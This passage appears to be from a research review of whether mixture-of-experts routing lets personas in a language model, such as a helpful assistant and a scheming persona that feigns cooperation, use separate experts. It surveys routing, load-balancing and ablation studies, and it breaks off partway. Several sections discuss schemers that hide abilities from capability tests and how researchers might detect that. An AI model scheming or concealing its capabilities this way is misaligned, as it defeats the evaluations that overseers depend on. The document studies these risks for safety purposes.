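# Whether mixture-of-experts routing could give personas separate computational machinery

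## Experts, routers, personas and what separate machinery would mean

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model in which some layers hold many parallel sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few run for each token (a word or a piece of one). In the older, dense design, every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. Developers adopted the MoE design because it lets them add parameters to a model without a matching increase in the computation for each token. The same model can answer as a helpful assistant and, with a different prompt or different training, as a schemer who feigns cooperation while pursuing other ends. Because an MoE model can run different tokens through different experts, these two characters might use different parts of the network. If they do, either might have abilities that the other lacks.

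Whether personas have separate machinery affects how dangerous a misaligned one could be and how people could find out. A scheming persona that uses all the assistant's machinery has the model's full competence, so tests of the assistant's abilities are a fair guide to the schemer's. A schemer that uses only part of that machinery may be weaker than the model it runs on. But one with some machinery of its own could have abilities that no test of the assistant would reveal.

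### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

MoE models are a variant of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector, the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes each layer as making two additions to this vector. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately and adds the result. Later layers receive only the running sum.

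An MoE layer keeps the attention and replaces the single large feed-forward network with many small ones, called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in April 2025, is a good example because much of the research uses it. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and 8 experts in each layer run for each token.

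Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, write out the computation. The router, a small learned matrix W with one row per expert, multiplies the hidden state h and produces one score for each expert:

r = Wh

The layer keeps the eight experts with the highest scores and ignores the other 120. A softmax function turns the eight surviving scores into positive weights that add up to one:

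gⱼ = exp(rⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ), with the sum running over the chosen experts

Each chosen expert fⱼ then processes the same h, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights:

y = Σⱼ gⱼ fⱼ(h)

If a layer chose only two experts, with scores of 2 and 1, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top-ranked expert has a weight of about 0.42, compared with 0.125 if all eight chosen experts were weighted equally.

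There are about 1.4 × 10¹² ways to choose 8 experts from 128, and the model makes such a choice in each of its 48 layers, so in principle a character could have a combination of experts to itself. But two randomly drawn sets of eight share only half an expert on average, so two tokens going to different experts is not evidence that different characters were speaking.

The router also chooses experts for each token at each layer, never for a character as a whole. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) point out in *Mixture-of-Experts* that two tokens of one sentence can follow different expert paths (the sequence of experts from the first layer to the last). The same word can also go to different experts in different contexts. With eight experts per token, a 1,000-token answer involves 8,000 expert selections in every layer, about 62 for each expert if use is even. Use is never quite even, but a page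 of a character's speech will still involve far more than eight experts per layer.

A character can still influence routing through the hidden state, which is the router's only input. The instruction to play a schemer sits in earlier tokens, and attention carries traces of it into the hidden states of later ones. Those traces affect the router only to the extent that they lie along the directions given by the rows of W, of which there are at most 128 in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A hidden state could therefore encode clearly that the speaker is a schemer and still send its token to the same eight experts as it would without that information. Interpretability researchers call a direction in the hidden state a feature when it stands for one recognisable concept. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the hidden state as a much longer list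 of numbers, nearly all of them zero. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to predict which experts a token will reach.

Load balancing and shared experts also affect how much computation any two tokens have in common. Without load balancing, a router tends to favour the few experts that did well early in training, and the others learn little. Load balancing counters this during training, usually by penalising uneven use, and it also influences what the experts specialise in. A shared expert runs for every token, whatever the router picks. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B picks 10 of its 512 experts for each token and adds one shared expert, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as a baseline of knowledge that also steadies the routing. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier and smaller model from the same team, has no shared expert, so in this respect it is more likely to give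 personas separate machinery.

### What every token uses

The published dimensions of Qwen3-30B-A3B are enough to calculate how much of the model every token uses, whatever the router does. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, 32 attention heads for queries and 4 each for keys and values, a head size of 128, and experts 768 units wide. Hugging Face's *Qwen3MoE* documentation adds a vocabulary of 151,936 entries, with separate tables for reading tokens in and for predicting them.

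Attention in one layer consists of four matrices, which together hold 2,048 × (4,096 + 512 + 512 + 4,096), or 18.9 million parameters. An expert consists of three matrices of 2,048 × 768, or 4.7 million. Over the whole model this gives:

| Part of the model | Parameters (billions) | Which tokens use it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.91 | All |
| Vocabulary tables, input and output | 0.62 | All |
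| Routers | 0.01 | All |
| The 8 chosen experts in each layer | 1.81 | Depends on the router |
| The 120 other experts in each layer | 27.18 | None, for this token |

The sum is 30.5 billion parameters, with 3.35 billion active for any one token. Qwen's model card gives nearly the same figures, 30.5 and 3.3 billion. Of the active parameters, 1.54 billion, or 46 per cent, are the same for every token. That count includes the whole input table, although each token uses only one row of it. Without the table, the common part is 1.23 of 3.04 billion, or 40 per cent.

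Even if two characters' tokens never went through the same expert, the characters would still share all of this. Their tokens would also read from and write to hidden states of the same form, because the same attention matrices process them. Complete separation is therefore impossible in a model of this design, but the characters might still have separate capabilities, because a parameter count doesn't show which abilities depend on which parameters. Earlier research that Athmaram and colleagues cite traced the recall of facts to the feed-forward networks in the middle layers, and in an MoE model the router chooses among those networks.

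### Personas, dispositions and capabilities

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author. To predict the next words of novels, speeches and forum threads, a model has to predict what very different people would write, so it learns to simulate many characters, each with its own traits and way of speaking. The paper calls these characters personas. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users interact with by default. A misaligned persona is one whose enacted aims or conduct conflict with what developers and users intend.

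The word "router" has two meanings here. Marks and colleagues use it for a conjectured mechanism that selects which persona to enact, and they also write of "persona submodules" that would contain the logic for simulating characters. Both conjectures are about language models in general, including dense ones. An MoE router selects a few small networks for one token in one layer, and nothing in its design refers to characters.

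Personas can differ in what they tend to do without differing in what they can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give this distinction a mathematical form. For capabilities they borrow a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of success at a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a disposition (their word is "propensity") they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

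P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ measures the strength of the tendency, A is a scaling factor, and success is likely only while θ lies between the limits b₁ and b₂. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50 per cent and $500 with a probability of 1 per cent. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average. Reckless and very timid choosers both pass it up, though they might be able to calculate the averages correctly.

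Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of models towards one pole or the other of several such tendencies and measured how far each moved. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more traits and uses system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, to push the models. A system prompt changes no parameters, so a model can take on a new disposition without gaining new machinery. If a schemer lies where the assistant would tell the truth, that shows only that its disposition differs. The lie may draw on the same knowledge as the honest answer, and a good lie usually has to.

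### Owning, sharing and lacking a capability

A persona owns a capability when the model uses the parameters behind that capability only under that persona. Two personas share a capability when it depends on the same parameters under both. A persona lacks a capability when the model can exercise it under another persona but not under this one.

That "cannot" is a demanding condition. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability (competence) from successfully showing it (performance). *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent abilities, which the right prompt or steering (directly adjusting the model's internal activity) can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training.

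Marks and colleagues give the example of a character in a story who states that water boils at 50 °C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, so the knowledge is there but does not show. Or the author may believe it too, and then every character will be equally ignorant. A persona that lacks a capability would be a third case, like an author who knows the boiling point while writing one character but cannot recall it while writing another. Human authors do not work like that, but a network that leaves 120 of its 128 experts idle in every layer might.

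Ordinary role-play looks much more like shared machinery. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave six models a Norwegian reading test and told them to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly". Real pupils in grades four to six got 69 per cent of the answers right, while the models got between 95.6 and 98.5 per cent. The MoE model Mixtral-8x22B scored 95.6 per cent, and the dense Llama-3.3-70B scored 96.6 per cent. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) describes the difficulty with such prompts as requiring a model to suppress knowledge it has.

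The experiment did not examine which parameters produced the output. It also created the persona with a short prompt, which is a weak method, so it cannot show that a more deeply trained character would also keep all of the model's abilities. But whatever effect the fifth-grader persona had on Mixtral's routing, the model could still read.

To find out which parameters an ability depends on, researchers use ablation: they switch off part of the model and see what it can no longer do. Records of which experts ran are no substitute, because an expert can run without the output depending on it. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) accordingly asks whether switching off a family of experts breaks one ability and spares the others. For personas the test needs a further comparison, between characters. Suppose that researchers have located the parts a model needs to find flaws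 in software, under whichever persona it can do so, and switch them off:

| Before the ablation, the schemer … | Schemer afterwards | Assistant afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| shared the ability with the assistant | Loses it | Loses it |
| owned the ability | Loses it | Does as well or as badly as before |
| lacked the ability | Still fails | Loses it |
| had the ability, shared it, and hid it | Still fails, and now prompting and steering fail too | Loses it |

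After the ablation, a schemer that lacks an ability looks the same as one that hides it. The difference shows only in the intact model, where enough prompting or steering should bring out a hidden ability. If every attempt fails, the schemer may still have the ability and nobody has found the right prompt.

Ablations can mislead in both directions. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3, raised its perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Removing three experts from layer 47 left perplexity at 8.71. Anyone who removed the early three and tested only the schemer might conclude that those experts held the schemer's skills, when removing them had broken the whole model.

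Conversely, a lack of damage doesn't prove that an expert does nothing. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed seven of the eight active experts from single layers of OLMoE, a smaller open model. In each layer tested among the first ten, average prediction loss rose by less than 0.083 nats, or about 9 per cent in perplexity. In the last layer it rose by 0.431 nats, or about 54 per cent. Over much of the network, the remaining expert and the rest of the model can compensate for the missing experts, so a schemer unaffected by their removal from an early layer may well have been using them.

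## 1991 to 2025: experts that sort words, and the dispute over topics

The name "expert" goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, which Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published in 1991. They trained several small networks together with a gate that chose among them, hoping that each would take on a distinct part of the problem. In these early systems the experts made up the whole model. Later researchers made the mixture one component of a deeper network, as Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) recount in *ST-MoE*. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues scaled it to 137 billion parameters and reached the state of the art in machine translation. Their paper's appendix already listed experts with apparent specialities.

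When researchers looked at what the experts in large language models received, they found that each expert mostly handled particular kinds of words. A persona with its own machinery would be easy to picture if experts instead specialised in subjects, such as law or verse, or in types of speaker, such as liars.

### Experts for commas, names and numbers

Zoph and colleagues, most of them at Google, ran a batch of text through one of their models and checked by hand which tokens reached which expert. The model had an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, each with six MoE layers of 32 experts. In the encoder, one expert received almost nothing but commas. Others received articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper names, numbers, or words for colour and position. The model was trained to fill in blanks, and in every layer at least one expert specialised in the markers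 for those blanks. The researchers picked these clear cases from among many experts with no recognisable speciality.

The decoder's experts hardly specialized. Zoph and colleagues measured how widely each layer scattered the blank markers, using entropy, which is 3.5 when 32 experts receive equal shares. The encoder layers scored between 1.2 and 2.2, equivalent to an even spread over three to nine experts. Every decoder layer scored 3.4, equivalent to about 30. They suspected that the blank-filling task was the cause, because it gave the decoder short stretches of text with little variety. The result doesn't carry over directly to current chat models, although these are mostly decoders without an encoder.

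Their multilingual model is a closer analogy for personas, because a document usually has one language throughout, as it usually has one speaker. They found no expert that specialized in a language. One expert received both English "for" and French "pour", and another received articles and conjunctions in English, French, Chinese and Japanese. They attributed this to load balancing, an explanation that also applies to speakers.

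### Why load balancing works against an expert for a speaker

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write the usual load-balancing penalty as

L = N · Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ the average probability that the router gives to that expert. If the router picks one expert per token and uses all of them evenly, L is 1. It rises as a few experts take more of the tokens. What this does to specialisation depends on how many documents the fractions cover.

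Suppose a layer has eight experts, and the training corpus consists of monologues by eight characters in equal amounts. The router sends every token of a character's speech to that character's own expert, with full confidence. Over a batch that contains all eight characters equally, each expert receives an eighth of the tokens, so L = 8 × 8 × (⅛ × ⅛) = 1, and there is no extra penalty. Over just two documents, one spoken by the assistant and one by the schemer, two experts receive half the tokens each and six receive none, so L = 8 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 4. A router that ignores the speaker and sorts by kind of word, sending an eighth of each document to each expert, gets L = 1 in both cases.

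| Documents over which the penalty is computed | Router sorts by speaker | Router sorts by kind of word |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 1 |
| Two, with different speakers | 4 | 1 |
| Eight, one per speaker | 1 | 1 |

Two characters could avoid the penalty by splitting the eight experts between them, four each, but only if they always appeared together, and training mixes documents at random. With three characters, say the assistant, the schemer and a pirate, each pair would have to use all the experts evenly between them. The schemer and the pirate would then have the same pattern of use, because each exactly complements the assistant's. Since those two identical patterns must also add up to an even one, each must itself be even. To keep the penalty down for every pair, every character therefore has to use every expert equally.

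Experts can be used equally without routing every character's words the same way, though. The schemer's verbs could go to expert 3 and the assistant's to expert 5, as long as other words kept each expert's total use equal. Load balancing over small batches therefore discourages an expert that serves only one character, but still allows the character to influence where each word goes.

The penalty has a small weight in the loss, but it is enough to matter. At a weight of 0.008, which Qiu and colleagues use, the speaker-sorting router in the two-document case adds 0.024 more to the loss than the word-sorting one. Training would favour private experts only if they improved text prediction by more than that. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues lowered prediction loss by a little over 0.02 when they relaxed the balancing rule.

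Real batches hold hundreds of documents or more, but training software splits them across many processors. According to Qiu and colleagues, most open-source frameworks compute the penalty separately for each processor's share, which is normally a few sequences, often all from one domain. In ST-MoE, the balancing groups usually held two to four sequences, so a group contained a few languages at most, and every expert had to process tokens from all of them.

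Qiu and colleagues tested the explanation by training models of three sizes both ways. With balancing over small batches, no expert received more than 15 per cent of the tokens in code, mathematics or English literature, and expert use barely differed between domains. With balancing over hundreds of sequences, many experts received more than 20 per cent of the mathematics tokens. Chinese law and Chinese literature shared many of their busiest experts, which hardly overlapped with the busiest experts for code. Balancing over hundreds of sequences also improved the models, with one of 15 billion parameters going from 48 to 54 per cent on a test of school mathematics.

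A larger batch has more tokens as well as more variety, so the team ran a control. They computed the penalty over a small random sample of tokens drawn from the whole batch and got nearly all of the same improvement, which suggests that the benefit came mostly from the variety. A model that switched to the looser rule a tenth of the way through training got only about half the benefit, because the router had already settled. Zoph and colleagues had tried balancing over the whole batch in 2022, and usually got worse balance and a worse model. Qiu's results cover several sizes of model with the current decoder-only design, and are a better guide to what such models do now. However, they rest on counts of how often experts ran, and the team did not switch experts off to see what depended on them.

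Loosening the load-balancing rule may not be enough to produce experts for whole tasks. In the experiments of *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), routing stayed diffuse whether or not the training objective included load balancing. When the researchers added a term that rewards sending each task to a particular expert, most of each task's tokens went to one expert, and accuracy stayed about the same. So a router can sort by task, but ordinary training does little to encourage this. Developers who want an expert for each subject mostly create one by assigning whole documents to experts.

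### Mixtral against OLMoE

In *Mixtral of Experts* (January 2024), Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues asked whether experts had specialised in subjects. Their model, Mixtral 8x7B, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. They ran it on parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts from different sources, and counted how often each expert was chosen in the first, a middle and the last layer. Scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers produced almost the same distribution. The only exception was a set of synthetic mathematics problems, whose distribution differed slightly.

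The router did seem to follow syntax. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, as did "Question" in English, and the tokens that indent code always did. In the middle layer, consecutive tokens also had the same top-ranked expert 24 to 28 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for random assignment. The top expert therefore still changes from one token to the next about three times out of four, even though the speaker normally stays the same.

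*OpenMoE* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about another family of open models and called the pattern "context-independent specialization". According to *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025), *OpenMoE* found no coherent pattern by topic, language or task, but some specialisation in things like special characters and auxiliary verbs. If routing were strictly independent of context, the question about personas would be nearly settled, because an instruction to play a schemer is context and so could not change which experts a given word reaches.

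Other work from the period suggested that these models did not need to sort by subject. Zoph and colleagues point to the "hash layers" that Stephen Roller and colleagues proposed in 2021, which replace the learned router with a fixed random assignment and perform competitively. Experts did specialise by topic when researchers routed whole sequences instead of single tokens, but *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) describes this specialisation as weak.

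Later in 2024 Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, in *OLMoE* (2024), reported clear specialisation in their own model. OLMoE has 64 experts in each layer and runs eight per token. For every expert E and domain D they computed

domain specialisation = (tokens from D that reach E) / (all tokens from D)

By chance, each expert would run for 8/64, or 12.5 per cent, of tokens, but many ran far more or less often. One expert in the first layer ran for nearly every token of arXiv papers. Expert use was much more even on a general web crawl. For Mixtral, the same measure gave values close to chance in every domain and layer examined. So the two teams disagreed at least partly because the models differ, not only because they measured different things.

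Muennighoff and colleagues suspect the reason is that Mixtral's developers made its experts by copying the feed-forward networks of a trained dense model, so all the experts began with the same knowledge. That is plausible, but Mixtral also has far fewer and larger experts, and its balancing rule may have differed too. Comparing two finished models can't separate these causes.

The team also measured specialisation in vocabulary:

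vocabulary specialisation = (occurrences of a token that go to E) / (all occurrences of that token)

For this they counted only the top-ranked expert. The results for layer 7 include some striking lists:

| Expert | Tokens read, and how often each went to this expert |
|---|---|
| 7 | "Jesus" 98%, "pray" 81%, "Quran" 80% |
| 37 | "Sunday" 100%, "Christmas" 100%, "Olympic" 100% |
| 43 | "Armenian" 100%, "Iraq" 95%, "Egypt" 86% |
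| 3 | "brother" 91%, "daughter" 78%, "husband" 70% |
| 23 | "Therefore" 55%, "So" 46%, "But" 38% |

Each expert handles a group of related words, which could pass for a topic. Expert 3, which received family terms, was among the three most used for books. Expert 4, which received many units of measurement, was used often on scientific papers and rarely on books. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that specialisation by word and specialisation by domain are closely linked, because a domain usually has its own distribution of words. Even a router that used only the current word would produce specialisation by domain.

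By the same reasoning, a character who talks about scripture will be routed to expert 7 whether it is a saint or a fraud. If the assistant and the schemer answer the same question in the same words, a router of this kind gives them the same experts. In OLMoE's later layers, routing depended more on the token the model was about to produce than on the token it had just read. In those layers, two characters will use different experts when they are about to say different things, but that doesn't necessarily mean they have different capabilities.

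OLMoE also examines when routing takes shape, by comparing the experts chosen at points during initial training with those chosen at its end. After 1 per cent of that training, up to 60 per cent of the choices already matched the final ones, and after 40 per cent, up to 80 per cent did. Developers shape the assistant persona mainly afterwards, by further training on instructions and preferences. The overall distribution of expert use in OLMoE stayed about the same over those later stages. Routing may still have changed for particular tokens, but shaping the assistant evidently did not require a new division of labour among the experts.

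The dispute continued after OLMoE. In 2026, Lasy and colleagues repeated the Pile comparison on a newer model and again found that routing by subject stayed close to the make-up of the corpus. In their account, each expert handles a collection of narrow, unrelated features, which is compatible with both this result and OLMoE's.

### The same word with another meaning

If domains differ in vocabulary, an experiment that separates meaning from words has to hold one of them fixed. Olson and colleagues, at Intel, held each fixed in turn. They took a thousand pairs of sentences from a dataset called WiC. The two sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, as when a person carries camping gear and sound carries over water. The researchers asked each model to define the word in its context and recorded which experts processed it.

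To compare models with different numbers of experts, they corrected the overlap for chance. If two occurrences of a word have o experts in common, out of k chosen from N, then

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Here k²/N is the overlap expected from random choice, so a score of 0 means chance overlap and 1 means identical sets. The team tested six models from the DeepSeek, Llama 4 and Mixtral families. In all six, the overlap was higher when the word kept its sense (p < 0.001).

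They then changed only one word in a sentence. In "My last show was glorious!", they replaced "glorious" with either "splendid", which keeps the meaning, or "notable", which doesn't. The closer synonym shared more experts with the original word, again in all six models. Both effects were generally strongest in the middle layers and in the larger models, although Llama 4 Scout, one of the smaller ones, also showed a pronounced effect.

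These results rule out strict independence from context, at least for the six models tested. Mixtral 8x7B was one of them, so its router does respond to meaning, even though its experts' workloads look nearly the same for philosophy and biology. Those workloads are totals over a whole subject, which can hide differences between individual tokens.

The effect is small, however, with average differences in the score of a few hundredths. In DeepSeek-R1, which picks 8 of 256 experts, a difference of 0.05 amounts to 0.4 of an expert per layer. A word would reach mostly the same experts with either meaning. The WiC experiment also has a possible confound, because two sentences that use a word in the same sense are likely to be about similar subjects. And the prompt asked for a definition, which may have made meaning more prominent in the hidden state than it is in ordinary text. The substitution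 experiment avoids the first problem but not the second.

Olson and colleagues also looked at something closer to behavior. They gave DeepSeek-R1 a task in a simulated laboratory and used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that was active on words such as "Wait", "probably" and "attempt", apparently when the model was expressing doubt or checking its work. Tokens with this feature were routed most often to a small subset of experts. This is a single qualitative example, and as with earlier findings, the routing may depend on the words rather than the doubt, since doubt has its own vocabulary. None of these experiments varied who was speaking.

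### Languages, layer by layer

ST-MoE's negative result on languages has not held up in newer models. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran translations of the same passages through four models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE, and compared how each layer distributed the tokens among its experts. Routing for other languages differed most from English in the first and last layers and was much closer to it in the middle layers. OLMoE, trained almost entirely on English, showed this pattern clearly for French and Chinese but not for most other languages. Phi-3.5-MoE sent every language to the same few experts in its first layer, which the researchers could not explain.

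The more closely a language's routing matched that of English in the middle layers, the better the models understood the language. Routing for Bambara, which the models barely understand, differed from routing for English throughout the layers. The researchers also nudged the routers in the middle layers towards experts that the models use for mathematics or medical questions in English. Average accuracy in the other languages rose by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points, so at least part of the link is causal.

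They then looked for individual experts that specialised in a language or subject. An expert qualified if the share of tokens it ran on was at least 30 percentage points higher in that language or subject than in general English text. In all four models, no expert that specialised in a language also specialised in mathematics or medicine. So in these models, the experts most tied to how something is said are separate from those most tied to what it is about. The subject experts' specialisation may still partly reflect vocabulary, as in OLMoE.

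Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, went further and switched such experts off. Working with Qwen3-30B-A3B, they called an expert exclusive to a language if that language dominated its use across the languages they compared. They blocked each language's exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers, and gave the model mathematics problems in that language. Some of the results, in per cent:

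| Exclusive experts blocked | Swahili: correct | Bengali: correct | French: correct | French: answered in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| Early layers | 6.8 | 53.6 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| Middle layers | 48.0 | 84.0 | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| Late layers | 20.4 | 72.4 | 88.0 | 3.6 |

Without its late French experts, the model solved the problems as well as before but almost never answered in French, so those experts determine the language of the answer rather than the ability to do the mathematics. Without its early Swahili or Bengali experts, the model misread questions in those languages, and accuracy collapsed. Blocking the experts of other languages changed accuracy by only about one percentage point on average. Reading Swahili comes close to the definition of an owned capability, because the model uses certain experts mainly for Swahili and needs them for little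 else. The mathematical reasoning seems to run through middle layers that the languages share.

This is the most encouraging precedent so far for personas, because it shows that ordinary training can set experts aside for a property of a whole document. But Swahili and English share few words, so a router that sorts words will separate them in the layers nearest to the text without representing the language itself. The assistant and the schemer both speak English. If they behave like two languages, the French case suggests that the separate part would be their manner of speaking.

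Several things may explain why Zoph and colleagues found no language experts in 2022. Chen and colleagues examined 128 experts per layer instead of 32, and counted how often each one ran instead of reading lists of tokens. The change in balancing that the Qwen team recommended in January 2025 would also favour such experts. Chance also plays a part. In *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) trained a very small model, with 86 million parameters, on English and German. They measured how much a token's routing revealed about whether it was testing vocabulary, grammar or sentence structure. In their main set-up, an untrained router revealed about a quarter as much as a trained one, because different kinds of token have different hidden states. When they mixed the two languages from the start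 of training, the specialisation concentrated on one language, and the favoured language changed between two runs with different random seeds.

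## 2026: experts as collections of unrelated features

By the end of 2025, researchers had found experts that respond to kinds of words, to meanings and to languages, but they still disagreed about what a single expert does. Five studies in 2026 gave five different answers. The question matters for personas because if each expert did one coherent job, ordinary training might produce an expert for a particular kind of speaker. An expert with dozens of unrelated jobs could hardly belong to one character, though some of its neurons might.

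### A core of experts for every subject

In January, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that a model uses whatever the subject. They took MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, and grouped its 57 subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, the humanities, and business and law. They put the questions to OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For each expert i and each domain they computed a contribution index:

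cᵢ = the average of gᵢ over the domain's questions

Here gᵢ is the router's weight for expert i, computed with a softmax over all the experts in the layer, not only the chosen ones. An expert with an index of 0.15 receives 15 per cent of the layer's routing weight in that domain.

The researchers call the core of each layer its "Standing Committee". To be a candidate, an expert had to rank in the top six or eight, depending on how many experts the model runs per token, in at least eight of the nine domains. The researchers kept every candidate that no other candidate beat on both average rank and consistency of rank.

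Across the layers of the three models, the committees had one to five members and received between 14 and 70 per cent of the routing weight. In layer 33 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, five of the 128 experts received 67 per cent, while in layer 48 a single expert received 14 per cent. In that model, two domains shared, on average, about 7.4 of their top eight experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite already has two shared experts, but a committee still formed among the others.

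If this holds generally, the same leading experts would process two different characters, so the characters would share more than attention and the vocabulary tables. But the researchers measured the routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end similarly whatever their subject, which may explain some of the agreement between law and chemistry.

To check whether the committees depended on the benchmark, the team repeated the analysis on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with web text in ten languages. They again found committees, with one to four members and 12 to 66 per cent of the weight. But across the 14 layers they list for web text, only eight of the 28 committee members also belong to the same layer's MMLU committee. A small core seems to be a general feature of these models, but which experts form it depends on the kind of text.

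The committee seems to do fairly basic work. Across domains, words such as "Which", "Suppose", "the" and "in" were repeatedly routed to the same experts in the committee, while chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many experts. The researchers also suppressed the committee in single layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the three layers they highlight, accuracy fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, and the model often gave no answer. They did not suppress other experts that were used equally often for comparison, so the damage may not be specific to the committee.

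### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, which appeared in April, offer an explanation for such patterns. The router's scores are Wh, so for any two tokens

‖Wh₁ − Wh₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

The bars around a vector stand for its length, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. If two hidden states are nearly the same, the right-hand side is close to zero, so the two tokens must receive nearly the same scores. The researchers also prove a tighter bound that gives most weight to the directions in which hidden states vary most.

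The inequality implies that tokens with similar hidden states have similar scores. The converse doesn't hold, because hidden states can also differ along directions that W ignores. Measurements in five models match this. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, and tokens with different hidden states sometimes had similar scores too. The paper's abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but these results support only "sufficient".

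On this account, experts specialise as a by-product of how the model arranges its hidden states. A committee of experts would reflect whatever the hidden states have in common, including the shared layout of test questions.

Load balancing may also affect which directions in the hidden state influence routing. In a simplified mathematical model, the researchers split each hidden state in a batch into a part μ that all the tokens share and a part that varies. They prove that the balancing penalty pushes the router to give μ the same score for every expert. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the experts' ranking or weights, so μ has no influence on routing. A character who speaks throughout a batch would contribute to μ. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer, the researchers saw the router suppress the shared direction in later layers.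 Two models trained without a balancing penalty did not show this effect, though they differ from gpt-oss-20b in other ways.

One of their experiments comes close to varying the speaker. They took solutions that 60 reasoning models had written to 30 competition problems in mathematics, and recorded which experts processed each text in three MoE models. For each text they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of the expert selections. They then compared two texts by dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in either. The results were similar in every layer:

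| Two solutions compared | Overlap of their experts |
|---|---|
| Same problem, different writers | About 60% |
| Different problems, same writer | About 60% |
| Same problem, same writer, separate attempts | Clearly higher |

The writer therefore affected routing about as much as the problem did. This is some evidence that a consistent voice influences which experts a text uses. But models also differ in vocabulary and solution layout, and either could produce the effect without anything like a character. The 60 per cent overlap is also larger than it sounds, because if both sets are the same size, three-quarters of the experts in each set are also in the other.

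Routing comparisons also depend on when the routing is measured. The team gave Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, pairs of related requests, such as explaining a concept in plain language and explaining the same concept in mathematical language. While reading the prompts, the model used almost the same experts for both requests in each pair. Once it began to write, some pairs stayed close and others diverged sharply, and the routing on the prompts did not predict which. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, the model used the same experts even for an exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon until it started its answer. Comparing two personas by the routing on their system prompts could therefore easily miss a difference that appears when the model responds in character.

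### One narrow job, or many

The geometric account explains why a token reaches an expert, but not what the expert then does. Herbst and colleagues, also in April, argue that an expert's job is usually narrow enough to name. They began with neurons, the internal units of an expert. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 of them. They tested how well single neurons could detect each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code. The best neurons in MoE models did this better than the best neurons in dense models with about as many active parameters. OLMoE, with about one billion active parameters, even beat a seven-billion-parameter dense model from the same family.

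The comparison somewhat favours MoE models. The researchers picked the best neuron from every expert in every layer, which is a large pool of candidates, and tested each neuron only on tokens the router had sent to its expert. Still, the gap was larger in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts.

They then tried to label whole experts. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which its weighted output, g‖f(h)‖, was largest at some token, and had a language model write a one-sentence description of the expert's role. A scoring model then used the description to separate ten passages that activated the expert from ten that activated others. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8. F1 combines the share of the expert's passages that the scoring model found with the share of its picks that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

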